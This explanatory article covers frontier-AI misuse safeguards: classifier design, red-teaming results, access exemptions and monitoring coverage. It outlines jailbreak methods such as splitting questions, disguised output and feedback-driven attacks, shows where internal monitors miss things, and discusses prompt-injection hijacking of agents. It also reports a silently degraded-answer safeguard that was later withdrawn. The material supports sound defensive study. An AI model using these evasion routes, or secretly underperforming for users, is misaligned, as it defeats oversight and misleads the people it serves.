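# Blocking classifiers and access controls for frontier AI models: how gaps arise and how developers check for misuse afterwards

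## What are blocking classifiers and access controls meant to stop?

Frontier AI models are the most capable current general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT. They can answer advanced questions in biology and chemistry. Most people who ask such questions are students, doctors, researchers or just curious, but a very small number may want to hurt people on a large scale. Developers want to avoid helping those few while still serving everyone else, and two of their tools for this are blocking classifiers and access controls. A blocking classifier is a separate model (or a lighter detector called a probe) that reads requests or answers and stops the ones it scores as dangerous. An access control is a rule or mechanism that determines who may use which model, and with which safeguards on.

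Neither tool works alone. Anthropic has published a layer-by-layer description of its own arrangement, which is easiest to understand by following a single request through it.

### One request, from user to model and back

A question about a virus might reach Claude through one of several access paths, such as a public app, an API key (the credential a customer's software uses to call the model), a platform for contractors, or an internal company tool. Before the model responds, the access control ties the account or key to a set of safeguards. Members of the public get all of them. A few customers with a legitimate need, such as a life sciences company, get a model without some of the classifiers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes manual vetting of the organisation, its record and its security before it gets this access.

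Next, the blocking classifier checks the question. If the question passes, the model writes a response, which may be a refusal because developers train models to turn down requests for help with weapons. A classifier checks the response too. In an October 2024 plan on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the output classifier updates its score as the text appears, so the system can stop a response partway through with little delay to harmless ones.

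The last layer is offline monitoring, which checks stored logs after the user has received an answer. Because no one is waiting for the result, it can be slower and more thorough. Anthropic's 2024 plan had a cheap model scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Offline monitoring cannot retract an answer, but it can reveal that someone got past the other layers, and how. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first of its periodic public assessments of catastrophic risk from all its models, Anthropic wrote that it had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring because the results were not actionable enough. This made the live classifiers more important, since offline monitoring is the only layer that rechecks traffic the others have let through.

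Anthropic also takes some measures that don't involve screening individual requests. It pays outside testers up to $45,000 for a new method of defeating the classifiers across a whole set of forbidden questions. It hires firms to search public forums and black markets for such methods and for stolen API keys. It also guards the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the classifiers.

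### Why add a classifier to a model that already refuses?

Developers use classifiers in addition to trained refusals because those refusals are easy to get around. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets a forbidden answer despite active safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for many questions within a subject. Anthropic said that when it first committed to stronger safeguards, universal jailbreaks were "widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use". In February 2026, the company believed that many highly effective ones were still circulating publicly and worked on most AI models that lacked such classifiers.

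A classifier makes the attacker's job harder. Jailbreaks exploit the main model's need to be helpful on every subject and follow instructions that users write, but the classifier has one narrow task and does not have to answer the user. The attacker therefore needs wording that gets a useful answer from the main model while both the question and the answer look harmless to the classifier. Classifiers also make repairs quicker. Anthropic estimated that it could often fix a newly found vulnerability within one to ten days by adjusting the classifiers, without major changes to the rest of the system.

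Classifiers take extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate work, which is one reason to keep them narrow. The first production version covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). A missing classifier is a fault only if the model is strong enough to need one, and Anthropic leaves classifiers off its weaker models. In February 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the older Claude Sonnet 4 ran without the enhanced protections because the company believed these models would give an attacker little help even with full access.

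### The attacker Anthropic had in mind

Anthropic designed its 2025 safeguards around a person or small group with a basic technical background, roughly an undergraduate science degree, rather than a state weapons laboratory. Such people want a known biological or chemical weapon but lack the skill to make one. After consulting biosecurity specialists from Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere, the company concluded that the work demands a lot of knowledge, often fails, and takes weeks or months. A novice would need a tutor to answer dozens of questions over that period, including questions about what had just gone wrong.

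If the danger lies in sustained tutoring, hiding single facts does little to reduce it. When Anthropic launched the safeguards, it said they were not intended to withhold something like the chemical formula for sarin. The attacks to worry about are those that work across many questions without making the answers worse, because a trick that works only once or produces vague answers is of little use to someone halfway through a long project.

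The assumption could be wrong, because a novice might get a good plan from the model in one sitting and then carry it out alone. Anthropic acknowledged in both 2025 and 2026 that it had no confident view on this. It thought this case less likely, but it also had less confidence in its safeguards against it.

Anthropic reported a controlled trial of how much its models could help people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Participants had two days to draft a plan. One group had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet group averaged 25%, users of Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and users of the stronger Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times the control score. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the level of concern. The Opus 4 score had a margin of 13 percentage points either way,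 which gives a range of about 2.0 to 3.0 times if the control score is held at 25%, so it was unclear whether the model had reached that level. Every plan also contained critical failures, and even a sound plan would leave much of the work of making a weapon undone. Anthropic itself acknowledged that nobody knows how skilled the attackers would be, that experts disagree about how much hands-on knowledge matters, and that the tests use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

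Unnamed actors have attempted to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to the radio station WDBO (2026). These cases appear in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse that the company found between December 2025 and August 2026. Terrorist attacks with biological weapons have so far been rare, with limited casualties, so the case for the safeguards rests mostly on how bad the worst outcome could be. Anthropic puts biology ahead of chemistry for the same reason, because a pathogen can spread by itself, while a chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, and each of those would be a chance to catch them.

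### CB-1, CB-2 and the term "ASL-3"

Anthropic ties its safeguards to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model calls for stronger protection. Two of them concern chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, sets them out in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy gives them descriptive headings, and Anthropic labels them CB-1 and CB-2 in other documents.

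CB-1 is a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, such weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. In February 2026 Anthropic said that its better-protected models might meet this description, but that this was highly uncertain. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, had likely crossed the threshold, according to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the assessment.

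CB-2 concerns novel weapons and a much better equipped attacker, such as a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The model must be able to "functionally substitute" for the expertise whose scarcity now holds such teams back. With its help, the team could design, test, produce and spread a new agent without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists it would need if it had only the best AI models of 2023. The weapon's potential consequences must be at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

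That wording dates from May 2026. Before then, the test was whether a model could significantly help such a team, which is a lower bar than replacing a world-leading specialist. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms, notes that Anthropic presents the change as a clarification, but it has practical consequences. In its August 2026 Risk Report, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic said that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the first of those claims would have been almost enough to conclude that the models met the threshold. The evidence for the second is thin in places. Anthropic also found that a later model falls short of CB-2, but MCNAIR's *Review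 of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that this finding relies on human-run tests with possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

Anthropic expects a CB-2 catastrophe to be highly unlikely because it would take a series of unlikely events: someone tries to make such a weapon, succeeds, and the weapon is then used or escapes. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, relays the company's August figures, which are 1–10% for an attempt by each potential attacker, 1–10% for the success of each attempt, and 5–20% per decade for release after a success. He thinks the last range is far too low, given the history of accidents. He is also suspicious of the argument's form, because Anthropic itself treats the first step as probably under way somewhere. The company's February report supports him on that point, citing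 credible evidence of secret weapons programmes.

"ASL-3", short for AI Safety Level 3, is an older term that is still common in this subject. In May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and switched on its biological classifiers, the term referred to a package of two standards. The deployment standard required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability, and the security standard required protection of the model's weights against most would-be thieves. The trigger for the package was a threshold then called CBRN-3, a forerunner of CB-1 that also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed this threshold, but applied the package as a precaution because it could no longer rule that out. It later left radiological and nuclear weapons out of this analysis because their makers are limited more by access to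 materials than by knowledge.

In its rewritten policy of February 2026, Anthropic stopped using safety levels to set the protections for future models. It had found fixed lists of controls too rigid, and it now describes what a developer should be able to argue. For CB-1, the argument is that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic still uses the term ASL-3 for its existing protections. It promises to "maintain or improve" them for CB-1, and to extend protections at least as strong to the most likely routes to a CB-2 weapon.

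### Going through a classifier, or finding none there

All of this can fail in two quite different ways. In a jailbreak, the classifier is running and the attacker's wording gets through it. In a safeguard gap, traffic reaches the model without a safeguard that the developer meant, or claimed, to apply. No classifier reads the question, so there is nothing to defeat except the model's trained refusal, and public jailbreaks often suffice for that. (An exemption for a vetted customer also leaves a classifier off, but there the developer has decided on it and checked the customer first.)

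A gap in classifier coverage is much more useful to an attacker than a jailbreak. A jailbreak that beats a good classifier takes skill and time to find, often makes the answers worse, and may stop working once the developer learns of it. An attacker who has access through a gap doesn't need that skill, and can get answers that no classifier cuts short for as long as the gap stays open.

A developer can fix a jailbreak by training a better classifier on examples of the attack, but a better classifier does nothing for traffic that never reaches it. Bounty hunters don't help either, because their job is to attack classifiers that are running. Someone has to notice that an access path lacks a safeguard, and there are no blocked requests to alert them because the classifier never ran.

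Anthropic had considered one version of this in a footnote to the February 2026 report, which discussed periods when its output classifiers might be down while the model went on answering harmful questions. It rated these periods as similar to, "although worse than", periods when a universal jailbreak is available, and expected them to be rare. The Next Web later reported that traffic from the company's human feedback platforms, where paid contractors converse with models and rate their answers, ran without biological classifiers for eleven months from May 2025, including when the report came out.

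## How does a blocking classifier work, and how well does it hold?

The blocking classifiers on Claude are mostly language models themselves. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds them. A classifier needs many examples of dangerous and harmless text, covering the wordings people might try, so the researchers had other language models write most of these examples.

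### From written rules to a trained classifier

The process starts with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what users may and may not get help with. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. Without a good allowed list, the classifier blocks too many harmless questions.

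Next, a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, writes questions for every category and then answers them. The researchers create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques. They also use a model to generate new attacks. They add harmless text collected from contractors to show the classifier what normal use looks like. If a new danger comes up, they can edit the rules and run the process again.

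This produces two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. The input classifier learns to block openly dangerous requests. It also learns to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, because a coded answer could look harmless when read without the request.

After each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. This probability is written p(y = 1 | t₁…t_k), where t₁…t_k are the tokens so far and y = 1 means that the complete answer is harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer there.

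The researchers train the classifier to minimize the total error in this estimate across every position in the answer. During training, they gradually replace the estimate at each position with the highest one up to that point in the answer. This matches real use, where the system can't undo a decision to stop, so a single high score partway through a harmless answer wrongly blocks it.

### What paid attackers managed

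Sharma and colleagues invited 405 red-teamers to break a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a helpful-only model would give. The researchers estimated the total effort at about 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, although nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five.

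This was a strong result, but the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which was too much for it to be usable. The more successful attackers had also found weaknesses in the grading. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others asked for very long answers, which gained points because of their length.

One report seemed completely successful, but this was because a fault in the surrounding software kept sending the user up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged the answer.

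The researchers then ran a sample of the attackers' prompts through different set-ups and found that almost all the protection against determined attackers came from the classifiers. The helpful-only model gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, a low figure probably because many had drifted away from the original question. Trained refusals reduced this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

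For a deployable version, the team used a smaller model for the classifiers, a set of rules about chemical weapons, and a much longer list of allowed content. This time the attacks were computer-generated, and some were of kinds not included in the classifiers' training. The attack success rate fell from 86% with trained refusals alone to under 5%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, with a more noticeable rise for chemistry questions, and answering took 23.7% more compute. The thousands of hours of human attacks tested the earlier system, so they don't show how well this version resists human attackers, and the tolerable refusal rate applies only to this version.

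People broke a later version in a public challenge that Anthropic ran with eight questions about chemical weapons. Although 339 participants got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got past them on all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average, and they had a grader's score for each answer, which a real attacker wouldn't have. The answers they got usually had less detail than those of a helpful-only model. Anthropic cautioned that the classifiers it put into production were smaller and tuned to refuse less, so they might be easier to beat.

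Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model of why partial protection could still matter. If an attacker must complete ten steps and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The model's weak point is that it assumes the steps are independent, when a trick that works on one question may well work on the next. The researchers call the model illustrative.

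### Reading the question and answer together, for less money

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses in the original design. An attacker could get a forbidden question past the input classifier by breaking it into harmless-looking pieces and having the main model reassemble them. The attacker could also ask for the answer in disguised language, which the output classifier had trouble recognizing because it never saw the question.

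Two tricks of this kind cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. The researchers were little reassured, because the gap between the two scores suggests that someone could find a trick that lowers the score less.

To address this, the researchers built an exchange classifier, which reads the response alongside the question while the model is still writing. It roughly halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities, but it cost 50% more to run than the older pair of classifiers. To save money, the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front of it to screen all traffic and pass on only the suspicious exchanges. This first classifier can be more sensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check, not a refusal.

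Using a linear probe for this first check reduced computation further. A language model computes many internal numbers, called activations, for every token it writes. The probe reuses these numbers, multiplying them by learned weights and adding the results to get a score, so it needs little extra computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

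Two answers can begin with the same harmless sentences, but only one may turn dangerous later. Ordinary training would push the probe's harm score for that shared opening towards 50%. The researchers therefore gave most weight during training to the stretches where the probe's harm score was highest, so the score can stay low until something dangerous appears. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger the probe.

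In the production system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older classifiers | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
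|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half of the unguarded model's detail. The costs in the table are relative to other classifiers, so the 3.5% can't be compared with the earlier 23.7%, which was a share of the cost of running the main model. The drop in refusals is also smaller than the reported comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but they measured the older design at 0.073% themselves.

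The robustness figure for the production system is based on a single vulnerability, which red-teamers found in about 198,000 attempts over about 1,736 hours. At the older system's rate, they would have been expected to find three or four in that many attempts, with about a one in nine chance of finding one or none by luck. The new system is probably better, but one discovery is not much to base a rate on. No red-teamer found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions. However, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two separate classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

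OpenAI also screens in two tiers. Cunningham and colleagues quote one of its system cards (the safety documents published with a model), which describes the first tier as a "fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether content is about biology. If it is, a second classifier that uses more compute checks it. Anthropic's first stage instead searches for signs of a jailbreak attempt. A topic filter has an easier task, but it has to send all biology content, including students' homework, for a second check, and in principle an attacker could get past it by hiding the topic. Anthropic has kept its two-stage screening on later models. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, a probe reads the activations of Claude Opus 5 on every request.

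### Why most blocks fall on harmless users

A classifier that refuses well under 1% of requests can still block mostly harmless ones, because harmful requests are much rarer still. If ten of one million requests are harmful, a classifier with 95% recall, meaning that it flags 95% of harmful requests, would catch nine or ten of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would also wrongly block about 1,000 of the other 999,990 requests. More than 99% of the blocked requests would therefore be harmless.

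A better classifier would still block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Perfect recall would catch at most one more harmful request, and halving the false-positive rate would still leave about 500 wrongful blocks. The figure of ten harmful requests is invented, but the conclusion holds whenever real attacks are much rarer than false alarms.

Wrongful blocks also disproportionately affect people whose normal work resembles what the classifier is built to detect. If life scientists sent 1% of the requests in this example and received all 1,000 wrongful blocks, a tenth of their requests would be wrongly blocked.

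Some false alarms have nothing to do with biology. Anthropic's customer help page, *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, lists encoded data, the long identifiers that programmers use for versions of their code, and overly complicated instructions as possible triggers. This is a side effect of training a classifier to flag coded text. Anthropic advises customers to send a blocked request to the older Claude Sonnet 4, and says researchers with a legitimate need can ask about an exemption.

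### Claude Fable 5 and its wide safety margin

Anthropic chose to accept many more false alarms with Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use. Anthropic put classifiers on Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier fires, the user gets a notice and an answer from a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, rather than a refusal. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

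Fable 5's classifiers covered much more than biological weapons and sent most requests about biology or chemistry to the weaker model. Anthropic said it made them this broad because it had become more worried about well-funded attackers and because its models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models beat specialised protein software at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill helps with gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

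The company calls this extra coverage a safety margin. It sets the classifier to block many requests that are probably harmless, so an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material in the margin. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). It also blocks a large fraction of "low-risk dual use", and benign work such as debugging should get through.

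Users noticed the margin at once. The day after the launch, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got a downgrade. The newsletter's article *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* says the model's filters are almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8.

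Anthropic reported that an outside bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. In the model's system card, Anthropic called breaking the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

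Fable 5 launched with another safeguard that the announcement didn't mention. If a user asked for help developing frontier language models, Anthropic would make Fable 5's help less effective without telling them, for instance by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, rather than refuse or switch to another model. Anthropic described this in the system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) believed this was the first time Anthropic had disclosed a safeguard of this kind.

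*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the launch, gives a plausible technical reason for the secrecy. Automated attacks often learn from feedback, and a slightly worse answer gives an attacker much less feedback than a notice does. For example, the AI Security Institute had published a method that finds universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers by repeatedly changing a prompt according to whether it gets flagged.

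But honest users need the same feedback. They can't report false alarms they can't see, and according to the essay, such reports helped Anthropic improve earlier classifiers. AI safety researchers, whose work often looks like frontier development, would also have to wonder whether any poor answer was deliberate. The essay also raises a good question: if silence makes safeguards harder to beat, why doesn't Anthropic use it for biology and cybersecurity, where a successful attack would do more harm?

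Anthropic backed down within about a day. It apologised and told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Requests about frontier development would still go to a weaker model, but users would see when this happened.

### Suspension and return

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Tom's Hardware reported that the order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, from using either model. Anthropic had no access control that could reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

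Anthropic argued that the jailbreak had reached only into the safety margin. In its tests, weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic was judging its own product, though it said US government testers had tried both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

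Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding work. That percentage covers one known technique and is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Part of the trouble was that companies and governments had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The rating depends on how much ability an attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

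The scale measures the gain from a jailbreak relative to other tools available at the time. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero now because every scanner detects the flaw. If Anthropic is right that other models could do the same work, the Amazon finding would presumably also score at or near zero.

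### Narrower rules, with professionals still outside

Anthropic then began to shrink the margin in August by rewriting the biology constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retraining the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing, mostly by letting through everyday health and classroom questions. The company gave no figure for recall, saying only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

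Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic says in *Made with Fable 5.1* that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, will see about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity classifiers. Some of that reduction comes from Anthropic now allowing the model to look for software vulnerabilities, not from greater accuracy.

The classifiers still send requests about virology, toxicology, molecular design, penetration testing and exploit writing to weaker models. More accurate classifiers won't help people in those fields, because the rules require blocking the work these people do. They need an exemption to use the full model for that work.

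## Who may use a model with its classifiers off?

A classifier can't identify who sent the request it is checking. A tester hired to break into a company's network and a criminal who wants to rob the company may ask a model for the same code. In its post on Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. It expects to block such requests on Fable 5 "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors".

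Before an honest tester can use a model with its classifiers off, the developer has to find out who the tester is and grant an exemption. The same is true for biologists, outside evaluators who measure what a model can do, the developer's own researchers, and sometimes contractors who produce training data. Developers check some of these people far more carefully than others.

### Customers with legitimate but dangerous work

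In October 2024, Anthropic planned to vet these customers by judging how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their intended use would be. Under its 2025 safety policy, the company could give trusted users a model with reduced safeguards only if it showed that other controls provided "equivalent levels of assurance". According to Anthropic's safeguards report that year, those controls could include vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and an incident response plan.

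This condition is hard to meet through vetting alone, because most vetting happens before a customer's first request, while a classifier checks every request. An honest company may later hire a dishonest employee, or a thief may steal its API key. Whether the protection is equivalent therefore depends on what the developer does after granting access. Anthropic says it monitors how trusted customers use its models, watches for leaked keys and sets security requirements. But it played down offline monitoring in February 2026, and it withholds some details of its vetting for safety reasons, so outsiders can't easily judge how closely it watches these customers.

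In February 2026, Anthropic reported that one major life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from its classifiers, and that a few hundred other users had them. It also offered Claude Gov, a product for the US government's Secret and Top Secret networks, with no classifier requirement and no fixed limit on users. Millions of people hold the necessary clearances, though they also need access to the networks. For Claude Gov, Anthropic relies on the government to vet people and control the sites where they work. The government grants clearances to people it trusts with secrets, whether or not their jobs require unfiltered answers about pathogens.

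With this many users, even a small risk per account adds up. Suppose, for illustration, that thieves had a one in 10,000 chance of getting into any given exempted account in a year. Across 10,000 accounts, the chance that they would get into at least one is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Few thieves would want a biological weapon, but a developer that exempts thousands of accounts should expect to lose control of one eventually.

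Anthropic narrowed its exemptions in November 2025. An exemption for a large organisation used to cover the whole organisation, but now covers only employees who can show that they need it. Anthropic still reviews security for the organisation as a whole. It also began to assess whether an applicant's activities or planned use of Claude could substantially increase the overall risk of harm.

The company's assessment of the remaining risk has become slightly more cautious. In 2025, it called abuse of a trusted customer's exemption "overall unlikely". In February 2026, it added "though not implausible" and said it expected to grant more exemptions over time.

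### Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic turned this distinction between users into two products, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They share the same underlying model and differ only in who can use them and which safeguards apply. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as having "relevant safeguards lifted".

The first partners came from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's collaboration to secure critical software. According to longform.social, cybersecurity organisations and critical infrastructure providers get a version without the cyber restrictions, and Anthropic plans a broader programme in consultation with the US government. The word "relevant" suggests that a security firm would keep the biology classifiers, but doesn't confirm it.

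This arrangement lets chosen defenders do work that no classifier could safely allow for everyone, such as writing exploits or testing a power plant's control systems. Defenders outside the programme have to use a weaker model for that work. Some also lose techniques that Anthropic classes as prohibited, such as evading antivirus software, although it acknowledges that defenders regularly use them.

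One objection to restricting access is that attackers can get similar help elsewhere. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on what the report means for cybersecurity, points out that Mythos 5 remains invitation-only while GLM 5.3, which the blogger considers equally capable, is freely available. The post offers no test results for that comparison, but if the comparison is right, the restriction mostly inconveniences defenders. Anthropic accepts part of this reasoning in its rules, since it wants Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that many widely available models can already find. As those models improve, the same rule should allow Fable 5 to do more.

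Professional biologists are further behind in getting access. In August, Anthropic said that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development" and promised trusted access for that work. Anthropic has reason to grant this access more slowly, because it says the model can now outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

OpenAI offers tiered access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities through a programme called Daybreak. In principle, tiers can match access to a customer's work more closely than two fixed products can. For example, a company might get help testing its own software but not writing attack tools. But the developer has more boundaries to enforce and has to move customers between tiers as their work changes.

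### Red-teamers and outside evaluators

Anthropic's bounty hunters attack a model with its classifiers on, so they don't need an exemption, but they do need Anthropic's permission. They must sign a confidentiality agreement and use a separate version of the model, where Anthropic can monitor their attempts and train on them. They may test the model only on eight harmful biology questions. As of February, the programme had averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025.

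Anthropic may soon depend less on bounty hunters. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026), a list of public safety goals, reports that the company built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounty hunters on the same eight questions and three generations of biology classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months. These are Anthropic's own results, and it has not yet published the details.

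Evaluators need the classifiers off to measure how dangerous the model itself is, because otherwise their results would reflect what the classifiers block. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 without its normal safeguards and with internet access, and tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled.

Vetting is a good way to establish that such a body is honest and competent, but it can't show what an unguarded model will do during the test. In some of the institute's runs, the models acted against real organisations. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its August report. An evaluator's exemption therefore has to cover the test environment as well as the people, and both the developer and the evaluator need prompt access to the test records.

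Evaluators may soon get deeper access. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company. It plans to publish a policy proposal by 15 December 2026 on what access these evaluators should have, who should pay them and how to protect their independence.

### Employees and contractors

Developers also need models with their classifiers off for their own research, as Anthropic did for its classifier training data and its trial of weapons planning. A flag on internal traffic could switch off the biological classifiers, and contractor traffic carried the same flag. The Next Web reports that outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted those contractors. Many people therefore had unfiltered access, though no one had considered whether they needed it.

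Anthropic monitors internal use after the fact, but mostly to catch misbehaviour by its models. One monitor reads the outputs of the most common agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model work through a task using tools. Another reads both prompts and outputs. It samples 25% of the traffic from common coding scaffolds in which a model might take a consequential action, 0.2% of other internal API traffic that shows signs of tool use, and 0.02% of everything else, though not consistently. After further filtering, researchers review about 50 cases a week by hand.

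An employee who simply asked a model about a pathogen would probably go undetected by these checks. If the monitor drew its 0.02% sample at random, it would have about a 1% chance of picking up at least one of 50 such questions. Even then, it might not flag the question. According to thezvi, the monitors look for a model deceiving its user, sabotaging a task, weakening security or evading oversight, and his list doesn't include a person seeking help with a weapon. Anthropic also leaves some non-coding use out of this monitoring, though it logs most of that traffic and could search it later.

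Outside testing of this system has been limited. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking it and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. None was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. thezvi first took this as good news, but changed his mind because it means Anthropic already knew of worse ones.

At the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Both changes apply only to agents, so they may do little to catch an employee who uses an ordinary chat to learn about weapons.

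### Could a stranger hijack an exempted agent?

Agents can also be exempt from classifiers, and they may read web pages and files written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in that material in the hope that the agent will follow them. The August Risk Report considers what might happen if an exempt agent with broad internet access followed such instructions and began doing weapons-related work for the attacker. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a biological weapon this way.

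One of Anthropic's arguments is that running a capable model is expensive, so a reliable way to hijack agents would be valuable to people who want to run ordinary jobs at someone else's expense. They would also have an easier time than a weapon-maker, because they wouldn't need an agent that is exempt from the classifiers. No significant operation of this kind is known to have succeeded, which Anthropic takes as some evidence that the practical barriers to hijacking are too high.

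The strength of this evidence depends on the probability, d, that such an operation would exist and people would have heard about it if hijacking were practical. If hijacking is impractical, there will be no operation to hear about, so hearing of none multiplies the odds that hijacking is practical by 1 − d. If someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that hijacking is practical, that chance falls to about 2% when d is 90%, but only to about 15% when d is 30%.

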